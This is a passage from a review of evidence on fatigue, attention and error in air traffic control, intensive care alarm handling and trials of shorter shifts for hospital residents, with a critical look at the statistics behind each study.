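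Errors might not rise in proportion to a decline in attention, for several reasons. A controller who overlooks two converging aircraft can still catch them on the next scan. Bailey also counted time rather than traffic. If supervisors leave controllers on position for longer when the sector is quiet, the late minutes of long stints are easier than the early ones, which could hide a decline in attention. Controllers who feel tired may ask for relief sooner, which would hide it too. A constant error rate shows that the working arrangements as a whole keep risk fairly level for the first two hours, but not that a controller is as alert after 90 minutes as after ten.

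Another of Della Rocco's results avoids the exposure problem because it compares errors only with other errors. For about 1,000 en route errors, investigators had recorded whether the controller knew that the error was developing, and fewer than half did. Controllers knew in 52% of minor errors, 34% of moderate ones and none of the six major ones, which suggests that the worst errors are the ones controllers don't notice developing. But awareness had almost no correlation with time on position (0.002). If controllers lacked a proper picture of the traffic just after taking over, or if their attention faded late in a stint, they should have been unaware of their errors more often at those times. The correlation supports neither effect, though it could miss both if they were equally strong and cancelled out.

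### The position relief briefing

Before researchers had exposure data, the handover seemed the likely cause of errors made soon after a controller took over a position. The incoming controller has to learn a changing traffic situation from someone who is about to leave, and many of the FAA's efforts to reduce these early errors focused on the position relief briefing.

Bailey and colleagues describe how one controller hands over to another. The incoming controller reads the latest notices for the sector, then studies the radar display and the flight information and watches the outgoing controller at work. The outgoing controller uses a checklist to give a spoken briefing, which the facility records. The briefing covers matters such as aircraft in holding patterns, aircraft cleared to leave an airport but not yet airborne, and agreements with other controllers. After the incoming controller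 takes over, the outgoing one stays to watch, usually for less than 30 seconds.

Much of a good handover is mental work by the incoming controller. In a model developed for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, the incoming controller first has to work out the outgoing controller's plan, which may depend, for instance, on turning a particular aircraft in the next ten minutes. They then have to project the traffic forward under that plan and look for conflicts that the briefing left out before they can form their own plan. A controller who knows the sector well may skip these steps and rely on a general feel for the traffic, and the recording of the handover will sound complete even if they do.

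This makes an incomplete picture of the traffic a plausible cause of early errors. In 70% of the 1,965 errors, the investigator marked that the controller had failed to notice, understand or project forward something on the radar display. But these errors were spread over time on position in much the same way as errors in general. If an incomplete picture were mainly a problem in the first few minutes, these errors should have been more concentrated there.

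The evidence that the briefings themselves caused errors is no stronger. Investigators marked the briefing as a factor in 455 errors, or 23%. Only 95 of these happened in the first ten minutes after the controller took over, and 15 happened after more than an hour and a half. A bad briefing can lead to an error much later. In one case, two sectors were combined, the outgoing controller failed to pass on the radar identification of one aircraft, and the error came 31 minutes later. Still, briefings seem unlikely to have caused many errors an hour or more afterwards.

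Investigators may have recorded briefing problems too readily. Controllers and managers told Bailey's team that investigators often noted any breach of procedure, such as a forgotten checklist, even if it had nothing to do with the error. Of the 455 cases, only 37 contained any detail about what was wrong with the briefing. Those 37 look more like a real handover problem, since just over half of the errors came within ten minutes of the handover. In that period, investigators recorded five incomplete briefings and nine failures to use information that the briefing had included. Between 10 and 20 minutes, they recorded four incomplete briefings and two failures to use information. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that a more thorough checklist would address only part of the problem.

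Other researchers suggested that controllers often take over when traffic is heavy, but Bailey's team found that this depends on the reason for the handover. When one controller relieves another for a break, traffic is usually light enough for the change to be safe, and none of the reports mentioned outside pressure to hurry. When a colleague took over part of a struggling controller's work, the reports described rushed handovers, because the controller had asked for help too late or the supervisor had been slow to provide it. Only 13 of the 74 reports that discussed a briefing involved this kind of help, so late help is a hazard but can't account for most of the early errors.

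A large share of errors continued to come early in controllers' stints despite successive efforts to improve briefings, and the exposure figures suggest why. If the error rate is constant, that share depends only on how long stints last. If better briefings cut errors by a fifth throughout each stint, the first 30 minutes would still contain half of the remaining errors, and the briefings would appear to have failed.

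The same reasoning undermines a proposal by Bailey's team. They suggested that if exposure turned out to be the cause, the FAA could reduce errors by avoiding unnecessary handovers when the outgoing controller has been on position for ten minutes or less. But if errors occur at a constant rate, their number depends on the total time worked, and someone has to work those minutes with or without a handover.

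No one knows whether any of the briefing reforms made controllers safer. Schroeder and colleagues listed 222 error-reduction initiatives from 1986 to 2005 and found little documentation of which had worked. The FAA kept introducing measures without systematically checking the results of earlier ones.

### The 2-2-1 schedule and alertness on shift

Time on position covers an hour or two. Fatigue builds up over a shift and a working week, and many US controllers have worked a week that seems designed to produce it. A week on the 2-2-1 schedule, with its ever earlier starts, might look like this:

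| Shift | Hours | Time off before the next shift |
|---|---|---|
| Evening | Monday 3 p.m. – 11 p.m. | 15 hours |
| Evening | Tuesday 2 p.m. – 10 p.m. | 10 hours |
| Day | Wednesday 8 a.m. – 4 p.m. | 14 hours |
| Day | Thursday 6 a.m. – 2 p.m. | 8 hours |
| Midnight | Thursday 10 p.m. – Friday 6 a.m. | 81 hours |

The schedule appeals to controllers because it fits five shifts into less than four days. They then have more than three days off (last column), compared with 64 hours for someone working from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays.

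This schedule cuts into controllers' sleep. After the second evening shift, the controller has ten hours to travel home, sleep and return. The 6 a.m. start then shortens the next night's sleep. Before the midnight shift, the controller has only eight hours off, in the afternoon and evening, when most people find it hard to sleep. Shifts also move earlier through the week, which makes the problem worse because the body clock adjusts more easily to later hours than to earlier ones. Research that Della Rocco cites found that controllers on this schedule slept less and less as the week went on.

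The effect on performance is less clear. In an FAA laboratory study of the 2-2-1 schedule, scores on complex tasks fell by 8% to 12%, but only on the midnight shift. A study of US Air Force controllers whose shifts moved later through the week found no difference between midnight and other shifts, except that controllers tended to learn tasks less well on midnight shifts. The results might differ because the Air Force schedule was easier, but the studies also used different people and tests.

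The error data that Della Rocco analysed don't show whether the schedule is dangerous, because they don't include the controller's shifts over the previous week, although the FAA started asking for these in 1987. The data do show fewer errors on the fifth day of the working week. On a 2-2-1 schedule this is the midnight shift, when there is much less traffic, so the drop is weak evidence of how well the controllers were performing.

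Researchers can measure sleep and alertness directly instead of waiting for rare errors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Schedule Changes for Air Traffic Service (ATS) Providers* (Orasanu, Parke and colleagues, 2012) describes a large NASA field study of 211 controllers at 30 en route centres, terminal radar facilities and towers. For 14 days, the controllers wore wrist monitors that recorded when they were active and when they slept. They also kept sleep logs, rated their own sleepiness and workload, and took a short alertness test. Two weeks is long enough to compare the same person before and during several kinds of shift, including the midnight shift.

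In 2010, 3,268 people completed a separate online survey that was open to the whole workforce. People who feel exhausted may be more likely to fill in a survey about fatigue, so the results are better evidence of which schedules and conditions people find tiring than of how common fatigue is. The researchers mainly wanted to give the FAA a baseline for judging later changes to schedules. That would answer one of Schroeder's complaints, but only if somebody repeats the measurements after the changes.

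Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, tracked controllers' alertness within single shifts. Seventeen en route controllers took a three-minute test before their shifts, during breaks and after they finished, producing 471 valid tests. A signal appeared on a screen every three seconds, and the controller pressed a button as quickly as possible. A response slower than half a second counted as a lapse, and one slower than a second as a miss.

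Controllers reacted more slowly and had more lapses after a shift than before it. Misses stayed rare throughout. Drogoul and colleagues think the controllers compensated for fatigue by giving up some speed to stay accurate. The test is weak evidence for that idea because it required the same response to a regular, obvious signal. Controllers had no difficult judgements to make, so they had no clear way to trade speed for accuracy.

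The results for night work are weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. Controllers reported feeling much sleepier on evening and night shifts, but their average reaction times and lapses did not differ significantly from those on daytime shifts. Only the fastest tenth of their responses slowed more by the end of a night shift. With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also grouped shifts ending at midnight with those running until 6 a.m., which would dilute any effect of working before dawn.

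The researchers also compared the controllers with 36 volunteers who had been awake for 20 hours. The controllers reacted more slowly than the volunteers even before their shifts began, which the researchers took as a sign of lasting fatigue from too little sleep and recovery. But the controllers were on average 42 years old and the volunteers 23, and reactions slow with age. The volunteers also took the test in a laboratory. A fairer comparison would be with the same controllers after a week's holiday.

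These lapses are hard to connect with the error records. Controllers' reactions slow over a shift, yet Della Rocco found fewer errors in the second half of a shift than in the first. The error rate may not have fallen, because it is not known how much traffic controllers handled in each half. Even if it did fall, both findings could be correct, because a fraction of a second makes little difference when a conflict takes minutes to develop. Slower reactions may signal that longer and more dangerous lapses are becoming likely, but a study of 17 people is far too small to test this when controllers make one error in thousands of stints.

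### Events missing from the records

An error enters the records only when separation is lost. If a controller overlooks a conflict for two minutes and then notices it in time to turn one of the aircraft, that does not count as an operational error. The records therefore count failures of the whole system, including pilots and colleagues who might have stepped in, and leave out lapses of attention that were caught in time.

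Some losses of separation also went unreported. In the mid-1980s, the FAA installed software in en route centres that alerts a manager whenever aircraft come too close. Controllers called it the "snitch patch". When Schroeder's team wrote in 2006, terminal radar facilities and towers still relied on reports from the controllers themselves, colleagues, supervisors or pilots. Terminal facilities account for only 22% of the errors in Della Rocco's data, and nobody can tell how much of the difference from en route centres is due to safer work and how much to unreported errors. Bailey's team thought that fear of punishment also made controllers less frank about what they had been thinking, even when the error was on record.

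Confidential reporting, in which staff describe errors with some protection from punishment, can reveal more events but can also leave them divided between separate counts. The US transport department's inspector general warned that losses of separation described only in confidential reports might be missing from the FAA's official total (DOT OIG, 2013).

Definitions have changed as well. The FAA has used several severity scales since 1985 and has repeatedly altered its investigation form. The inspector general's report describes landings that the FAA had allowed under a waiver of the normal spacing rules. The FAA's safety oversight office later judged the waiver unsafe, revoked it and reclassified the landings as operational errors. Investigators also cited the relief briefing in 5% of the errors in Della Rocco's sample and 23% of those in the 2008 study. The two samples cover different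 mixes of facilities, but a change in how people filled in the form is a more likely explanation than briefings becoming four times worse. According to Darby, the FAA had changed its reporting and investigation rules again by 2012, so later totals are not directly comparable with these earlier figures.

The gaps in the records matter most at night, when fatigue should be at its worst. Only 37 of the 3,222 errors Della Rocco studied, or just over 1%, happened between midnight and 5 a.m. Della Rocco could not obtain traffic counts by hour, so the error rate per flight for those hours is unknown. It would be about average if they carried 1% of the traffic, but more than double the average if they carried half a percent. The database's shift labels are also unreliable. Of the 72 errors labelled as midnight-shift errors, 20 happened at hours that didn't fit a midnight shift, perhaps because some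 facilities call the evening shift the "night" shift.

Voluntary reports have the same weakness. Another study in Della Rocco's report searched 5,773 air traffic reports that pilots, controllers and others had sent to a confidential NASA scheme, and found 153 that described fatigue. Only 8% of these concerned events between midnight and 6 a.m., while 36% concerned events in the afternoon. Most of this difference may again be due to there being more traffic in the afternoon, though controllers can be tired then too.

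After correcting the shift labels, Della Rocco found one difference in the kinds of error controllers made at night. Mistakes in entering or updating flight information contributed to 37% of midnight-shift errors, compared with 15% to 20% on other shifts. She suggested that falling alertness might be responsible. This fits what is known about the body clock, but light traffic could produce the same pattern. With few aircraft on the screen, controllers have less chance of misreading the radar display, so other kinds of mistake will make up a larger share of their errors even if they are no more common per flight.

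## Alarm logs and response times in intensive care

A hospital monitor logs every alarm it produces, whether or not anyone reacts. Intensive care researchers therefore start with much more complete data than air traffic error records provide, since those include a lapse of attention only if two aircraft came too close. But they have difficulty deciding which of several million alarms mattered.

### A month of alarms in San Francisco

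*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm stored from five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. About 45% were for heart rhythm, 24% for a vital sign outside its limits, and 31% for technical problems such as a loose electrode.

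Most of these alarms appeared only as text on a screen. The hospital allowed sound only for alarms it considered clinically important, but that still left 381,560 audible alarms, or 187 per occupied bed per day. The units had 77 beds and an average of 65.9 patients, so dividing by all the beds would give 160.

A nurse with two patients would therefore hear roughly 374 alarms a day from them, or one every four minutes, plus any from patients nearby. Other hospitals report similar numbers. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day in intensive care.

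Some patients set off far more alarms than others. One had atrial fibrillation, a persistent irregular heartbeat, and an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, when the monitor's upper limit was 130. The monitor sounded 211 alarms an hour for six days, or one every 17 seconds, because nobody raised the limit or silenced the repeated alert for a rhythm staff already knew about.

Four nurse researchers examined all 12,671 alarms of six types that signal a dangerous or abnormal heart rhythm. Using the heart tracings and, where available, blood pressure and oxygen readings, they judged 88.8% of the alarms false. When two of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

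| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers without pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm starting in the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a milder form of the fast rhythm) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm starting in the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

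The 88.8% figure applies only to these six alarm types, which made up about 3% of the audible alarms. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak electrical signal in most of the leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms examined. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, the false-alarm rate for everyone else would still be about 80%.

The researchers could not measure how many dangerous events the monitors missed, because they examined only moments when an alarm went off. Seventeen patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month, and several alarms preceded each one. GE Healthcare, which made the monitors, paid for the study, but the university team owned the data and blamed the monitors' software for many of the false alarms.

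### Why accurate detectors give mostly false alarms

A monitor can be accurate and still give mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose it checks for a dangerous rhythm 10,000 times, and the rhythm is present in 1% of the checks. Suppose also that it detects 95% of real events and correctly ignores 95% of non-events. Doctors call these two figures sensitivity and specificity. (Sensitivity in this sense is the hit rate, not d′.)

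There are 100 real events, and the monitor detects 95 of them. There are 9,900 non-events, and it wrongly sounds for 5% of them, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are true, or 16%. In general,

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)],

where the base rate is the share of checks in which the event is present.

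This imaginary monitor has a d′ of 3.3, so it tells events from non-events better than the fresh operator in the earlier example, whose d′ was 2.6. Making it catch every real event would barely raise the share of its alarms that are true, to 17%. Raising its specificity to 99% would bring that share to 49%. If the rhythm were present in only one check in a thousand, less than 2% of the original monitor's alarms would be true.

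The San Francisco monitors calculated each patient's heart rate every two seconds, or 43,200 times a day. If each calculation were a separate check, even a specificity of 99.9% would allow about 43 false alarms per patient a day. The true number would be lower, because successive readings are alike and monitors wait a few seconds before sounding an alarm.

Manufacturers could set stricter alarm thresholds, but monitors would then miss more real events. A missed cardiac arrest can kill a patient, while a false alarm takes a nurse a minute or two, so a lenient threshold seems sensible for any single alarm. Lenient thresholds become a problem when one nurse has to respond to dozens of alarms. The same tradeoff applies to other searches for rare events, including when people are prompted to approve an AI agent's actions.

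### True alarms that need no action

Many alarms are correct but require no action. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Treatment guidelines call for drugs only if the rhythm causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds, and just 12 of the 168 episodes lasted that long.

Delaying alarms by 30 seconds would prevent most of these unnecessary ones, but it would be dangerous because all 12 long episodes were life-threatening. They happened in six patients, five of whom died. The researchers suggested a ten-second delay instead, which would have removed 85% of the true alarms and kept those for the 12 long episodes.

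In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured false and unnecessary alarms separately at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They put up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses for 210 hours. Half of the patients were in intensive care and half were on an ordinary ward. An alarm was "valid" if it correctly described the patient's condition. It was "actionable" if it was valid and staff treated the patient or consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so.

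In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were valid, but only 13% were actionable. For heart rate alarms, 95% were valid and 1% were actionable. On the ordinary ward, most alarms were false and 1% were actionable.

These proportions differ from those in San Francisco partly because the alarms were different. Drew's team judged rhythm alarms, which depend on software recognising a pattern in a heart tracing. Most of the Philadelphia alarms in intensive care sounded when oxygen, heart rate, breathing or blood pressure crossed a simple limit. Better sensors and software could remove many false rhythm alarms, but they would do little to prevent alarms set off by correct readings just outside a badly chosen limit.

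Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found a similar shortage of useful alarms elsewhere. Across studies published up to April 2015, the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from less than 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 3% to 13% in children's intensive care. The reviewers did not calculate an average because the studies defined and measured actionable alarms too differently.

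### Whether frequent alarms slow nurses down

Nurses might respond promptly to every alarm even when many are useless, so the number of useless alarms alone doesn't prove alarm fatigue. Bonafide's team tested for it by timing how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after an alarm that sounded while no staff were there. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient over the previous two hours.

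| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Median response, intensive care | Median response, ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

The last figure in the tenfold rise in intensive care is based on only 27 alarms. The study's statistical model gives a smaller rise, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes. On the ward, the median response time was lowest after the most alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower. A quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for more than 57 minutes.

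Alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation. A very sick child may set off more alarms and also give the nurse more work, and the study was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness. Nurses may also have been learning about individual patients, since a nurse who has checked one child many times and found nothing wrong can reasonably expect that child's next alarm to be harmless. A better test of alarm fatigue would be whether the nurse also became slower to respond to a different patient.

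The same group later filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses on a children's medical unit. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), this larger study adjusted for other influences and found that non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. This counts against the earlier result for the ward, but it is weaker evidence about intensive care, where the first study found the steepest rise.

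Nurses in the second study seem to have judged which alarms were likely to matter. They responded to alarms for lethal rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They took 5.5 minutes if the patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention and 10.7 minutes otherwise. Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes, while those with more than two took 10.6. Nurses were also slower when family members were in the room, perhaps because a relative could call for help.

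Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in half the time their more experienced colleagues took, 4.4 minutes compared with 8.8. Experienced nurses may be better at recognising harmless alarms, or years of alarms may have dulled their reactions. The results fit either explanation. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* also reports that responses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, as they would if nurses were getting tired.

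Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in this study were actionable, and nurses responded to those in less than a minute on average. The hospital took this as a sign that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would be important. This is encouraging, but 50 alarms are too few to show how often nurses overlook an important one, and a short average could hide an occasional long delay.

Evidence from other hospitals is mixed. Paine's team found only one other study that compared the number of alarms with response times. On an adult ward, nurses took 58 seconds to respond to patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. But exposure to false alarms made no difference to response times, which suggests that the nurses were busy rather than distrustful of the monitors.

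In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025), Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most serious alarms and 132 seconds to confirm the least serious. It took an extra 128 alarms an hour to add one second to the confirmation time for serious alarms, but only about five to add a second for minor ones. These figures don't contradict the much longer times in Philadelphia, because confirming an alarm is not the same as examining the patient.

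The evidence that nurses choose which alarms to answer is better than the evidence that repeated alarms dull their reactions. Nurses have to choose when so few alarms need action, but patients then depend on a nurse's guess. That guess is most likely to be wrong when a patient who has set off many harmless alarms suddenly gets worse.

### Reducing the number of alarms

One remedy is to set alarm limits to suit each patient. Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, used the San Francisco data to see how often nurses did this. Nurses changed the limits for 51% of the 337 patients with heart rate alarms, after a median of 17.9 hours. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses recommends adjusting alarms within an hour of taking over a patient.

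The changes to the heart-rate alarm limits did not reduce the number of alarms, probably because they were too small. The median change was five beats a minute for the upper limit and one for the lower. In one case, a nurse reduced the lower limit from 50 to 48, and the alarm sounded 41 more times over the next 2.6 hours because the patient's heart rate kept dipping just below 48.

Nurses don't always have the authority to make larger changes. In Bonafide's first study, they needed a doctor's order to change a limit. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) report in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* that most Israeli hospitals have also left the decision to doctors. They studied the effect of giving nurses that authority in two intensive care units.

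Software can remind nurses to reconsider an alarm limit. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) tested a Philips program in a 56-bed unit. A window for changing the limit appeared on the bedside monitor if staff had silenced the same alarm five times in half an hour, or if the patient had been outside the limit for more than a fifth of that time.

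Alarms covered by the program fell by 4.7%, or about four per bed per day. Blood pressure alarms fell by 16% and heart rate alarms by 9%, but oxygen alarms hardly changed. The hospital had already relaxed its oxygen limit and lengthened the delay before those alarms sounded, so there may have been less room for improvement. The study compared two months before the change with two months after, without a control group, and Philips staff took part in the research.

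Hospitals can reduce alarms much further by changing the standard limits for everyone, but this can put patients at risk. Paine and colleagues describe a randomised trial that lowered the oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85%. Alarms fell by 61%, but patients had more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. Alarms at the 90% limit probably prompted staff to act before some patients got worse, even though many would have looked unnecessary.

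Delaying an alarm can work better if most problems are brief. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). But a brief alarm may still have been useful. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67% of lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. The log could not show whether the baby had recovered unaided or a nurse had turned up the oxygen.

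Computer filters are designed to remove false alarms without relaxing the limits that trigger them. They can compare several signals, since a patient whose blood pressure is still pulsing has a heartbeat even if one heart tracing is flat. A simple check of this kind could have caught some of the false alarms in San Francisco. In 91% of the false asystole alarms that Drew's team checked, a heartbeat was visible in at least one of the seven leads the monitor was already recording.

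*Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (2022), a review of 69 publications, found strong evidence that computer systems can reduce alarm fatigue. The most common statistical models were tree-based models, which classify an alarm through a series of yes-or-no tests. Most of the work dealt with technically false alarms, and the review called for more research on true alarms that need no action. Removing every false alarm in Bonafide's intensive care unit would have cut the total by only a quarter.

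### Whether patients do better

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) points out that excessive or poorly managed alarms can turn equipment meant to protect patients into a source of risk. But fewer alarms help patients only if staff notice more of the dangerous events, or notice them sooner. Few studies have tested this. Drew and colleagues noted that studies favouring alarm delays had not measured how the delays affected patients, and Paine and colleagues called for more rigorous research, including on unintended consequences.

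In Ruppel's study, researchers checked for harm by reviewing deaths and resuscitations, and found no serious alarm-related events before or after they introduced the software. The new limits therefore caused no obvious harm, but because there were no such events beforehand, the study could not show that patients had become safer. After the change, fewer nurses reported that they or a colleague had ignored an important alarm, though they knew about the new software when they answered the survey.

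The most encouraging result for patients in Paine's review comes from an ordinary ward, where the hospital monitored all patients in a high-risk group, with wide alarm limits and a delay before each alarm. Staff heard about four alarms per patient per day, and emergency rescues and transfers to intensive care fell. Much of the benefit may have come from the extra monitoring rather than from limiting the number of alarms. Limits that wide might also be unsafe in intensive care, where patients can deteriorate much faster.

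Training has had modest results. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that intensive care nurses handled effectively rose from 39% to 47% after training. They silenced, ignored or switched off the other 53% without finding the cause, or responded late. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, tested a reminder tool with 115 intensive care nurses, 53 of them in a control group. They measured how nurses managed alarms and how fatigued they felt, but neither study measured how patients fared.

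*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025) used a stronger design to study a different kind of alarm, which sounds when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up. The researchers randomly assigned 18 wards to reduce or remove these alarms at different times, and their main measure was the number of falls. A similar trial in intensive care could count late treatment, cardiac arrests and deaths, but it would need many units because such events are uncommon.

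### Alarm requirements in hospitals and control rooms

American hospitals have had to manage their alarms since 2014, after a series of deaths. In one case the press reported in 2010, a monitor gave several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, and none of the unit's staff remembered hearing them. Federal investigators, quoted by Drew and colleagues, concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

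The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued an alert about alarms in 2013. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, and the patient died in 80 of them. It named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. Hospitals reported these events voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher, and the reports can't be used to estimate how often an ignored alarm leads to harm.

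The commission then made alarm safety one of its National Patient Safety Goals. From 2014, hospitals had to treat it as a priority and identify their most important alarms. By 2016, they also needed written policies on matters such as suitable alarm limits and who could change them or switch an alarm off. The goal did not set a maximum number of alarms or a response time. It was still in force in 2025, and in January 2026 the commission replaced its list of safety goals with National Performance Goals.

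Nuclear control rooms have a different alarm problem. Few alarms should be active during normal operation, but a serious fault can set off many at once, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* therefore cover how designers choose, rank and group alarms. Reviewers check, for example, that normal variation doesn't trigger alarms and that the most urgent ones stand out. Designers can also suppress alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm for a pump that the crew has switched off.

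The best-known benchmarks for alarm rates come from the oil and chemical industries. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body based in Britain, considers an average of one alarm every ten minutes very likely to be acceptable for an operator in steady conditions. It calls one every five minutes manageable and one every two minutes probably too demanding. The San Francisco nurse with two patients, at one alarm every four minutes, would fall between the last two levels. The comparison is imperfect because a process operator usually sits at a console, while the nurse may be washing a patient when the alarm sounds.

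Hospitals can't simply copy control-room practice. Engineers know in advance how a pump should behave in each state of the plant, whereas a normal heart rate for one patient may be dangerous for another, or for the same patient a few hours later. Hospitals could still suppress alarms about conditions that staff already know about. Drew and colleagues proposed that monitors sound when atrial fibrillation starts or stops, but not while it continues. This would have removed about half of the alarms from the patient who set off 211 an hour, and a higher heart rate limit would have removed most of the rest.

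## Trials of shorter shifts and better handovers in hospitals

Hospitals have randomly assigned doctors to longer or shorter shifts and compared how many mistakes they made. This is the most direct test so far of whether limiting working hours reduces harm. Researchers can't use air traffic records to separate the effect of a night shift from that of light traffic, and a nurse's slow response to an alarm may be due to a busy day. Random assignment rules out many of these other explanations, as long as only the schedule changes.

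Most of the doctors in these trials were residents, who have qualified and are training in a specialty. First-year residents are called interns. Many American residents have worked shifts of 24 hours or more, far longer than a controller's or reactor operator's normal shift.

### How researchers count errors

Deaths have many causes, so a trial needs thousands of patients to detect a small change in the death rate. Trials in intensive care have therefore often counted medical errors instead. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) used an unusually thorough method to find errors in two Boston units. Six doctors followed the interns day and night for a total of 5,888 hours. Two nurses searched patients' charts, staff could report mistakes, and a computer program screened for signs of harm. Two other doctors, who did not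 know which schedule the intern was working, then classified each incident.

An error counted as serious if it injured the patient or had substantial potential to do so. Colleagues caught many of these errors in time, as when a nurse noticed that an intern had ordered ten times the right dose of a drug. Others reached the patient but did no detectable harm. One patient received an antibiotic despite a recorded allergy and did not react. An injury caused by an error is a "preventable adverse event".

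Direct observation finds mistakes that nobody writes in a chart. But the observers knew which schedule each intern was on, and they may have watched more closely when an intern had been awake all night. The doctors who classified the incidents could reject doubtful ones but could not add any that the observers had missed. When two observers watched the same care for ten patient-days, they agreed 82% of the time on whether a serious error had happened.

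Judgements about what was preventable vary even more. The Boston researchers found about 39 preventable injuries per 1,000 patient-days. A later trial in Toronto found 1.4, partly because its reviewers assumed that staff had followed best practice unless there was evidence otherwise. Toronto's units are unlikely to have been 28 times safer, so error rates can only be compared within a trial.

Researchers can study many more doctors by asking them to report their own mistakes than by observing them. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (2006) used monthly reports from 2,737 American interns, who reported more fatigue-related errors in months with extended shifts. These reports are weaker evidence than observed errors because interns who have just worked several long nights may be more likely to blame fatigue for a mistake.

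Even a well-measured fall in errors does not necessarily mean that fewer patients are harmed. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety*, a review of this research, recommends separating potential errors and perceptions of safety from actual injuries and deaths.

### Fewer errors on shorter shifts in Boston

In Landrigan's trial, three interns shared the work of a unit on the traditional schedule. Every second shift lasted 24 hours or more, and an intern with an outpatient clinic afterwards could be on duty for 34 hours. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work and no shift was meant to exceed about 16 hours. Each intern worked both schedules, one in each unit, and the researchers randomly assigned the schedules to the units.

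| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | Traditional schedule | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All errors by interns | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| Caught before reaching the patient | 70.3 | 55.0 |
| Reached the patient without detectable harm | 44.8 | 28.6 |
| Injured the patient | 20.9 | 16.5 |
| All errors in the units, by anyone | 193.2 | 158.4 |
| All preventable injuries in the units | 38.6 | 38.5 |

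Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule, and their diagnostic errors were more than five times as common. Errors by other staff hardly changed, so the interns had not simply passed risky work to senior colleagues.

The result is less certain than the published statistics suggest. Landrigan and colleagues put the probability of such a large difference arising by chance at less than one in 1,000. They counted 176 intern errors in 1,294 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 91 in 909 on the schedule with shorter shifts, which gives a probability nearer one or two in 100. A standard calculation from those counts puts the increase on the traditional schedule between about 5% and 75%, and even that range is too narrow if some patients or interns accounted for several errors. The difference in diagnostic errors, 24 on the traditional schedule and three on the other,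 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The trial was too small to show whether fewer patients were injured. The unit-wide rate of preventable injuries was almost identical on the two schedules. However, the researchers watched only the interns directly, so they could have missed injuries that other staff caused.

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (Lockley, Cronin and colleagues, 2004) measured how tired 20 of the interns were, using electrodes that recorded their brain activity and eye movements. When people are very sleepy, their eyes begin to roll slowly while they are still awake, and the researchers counted each half-minute containing such a movement as an attention failure. These movements tend to accompany lapses on the psychomotor vigilance task.

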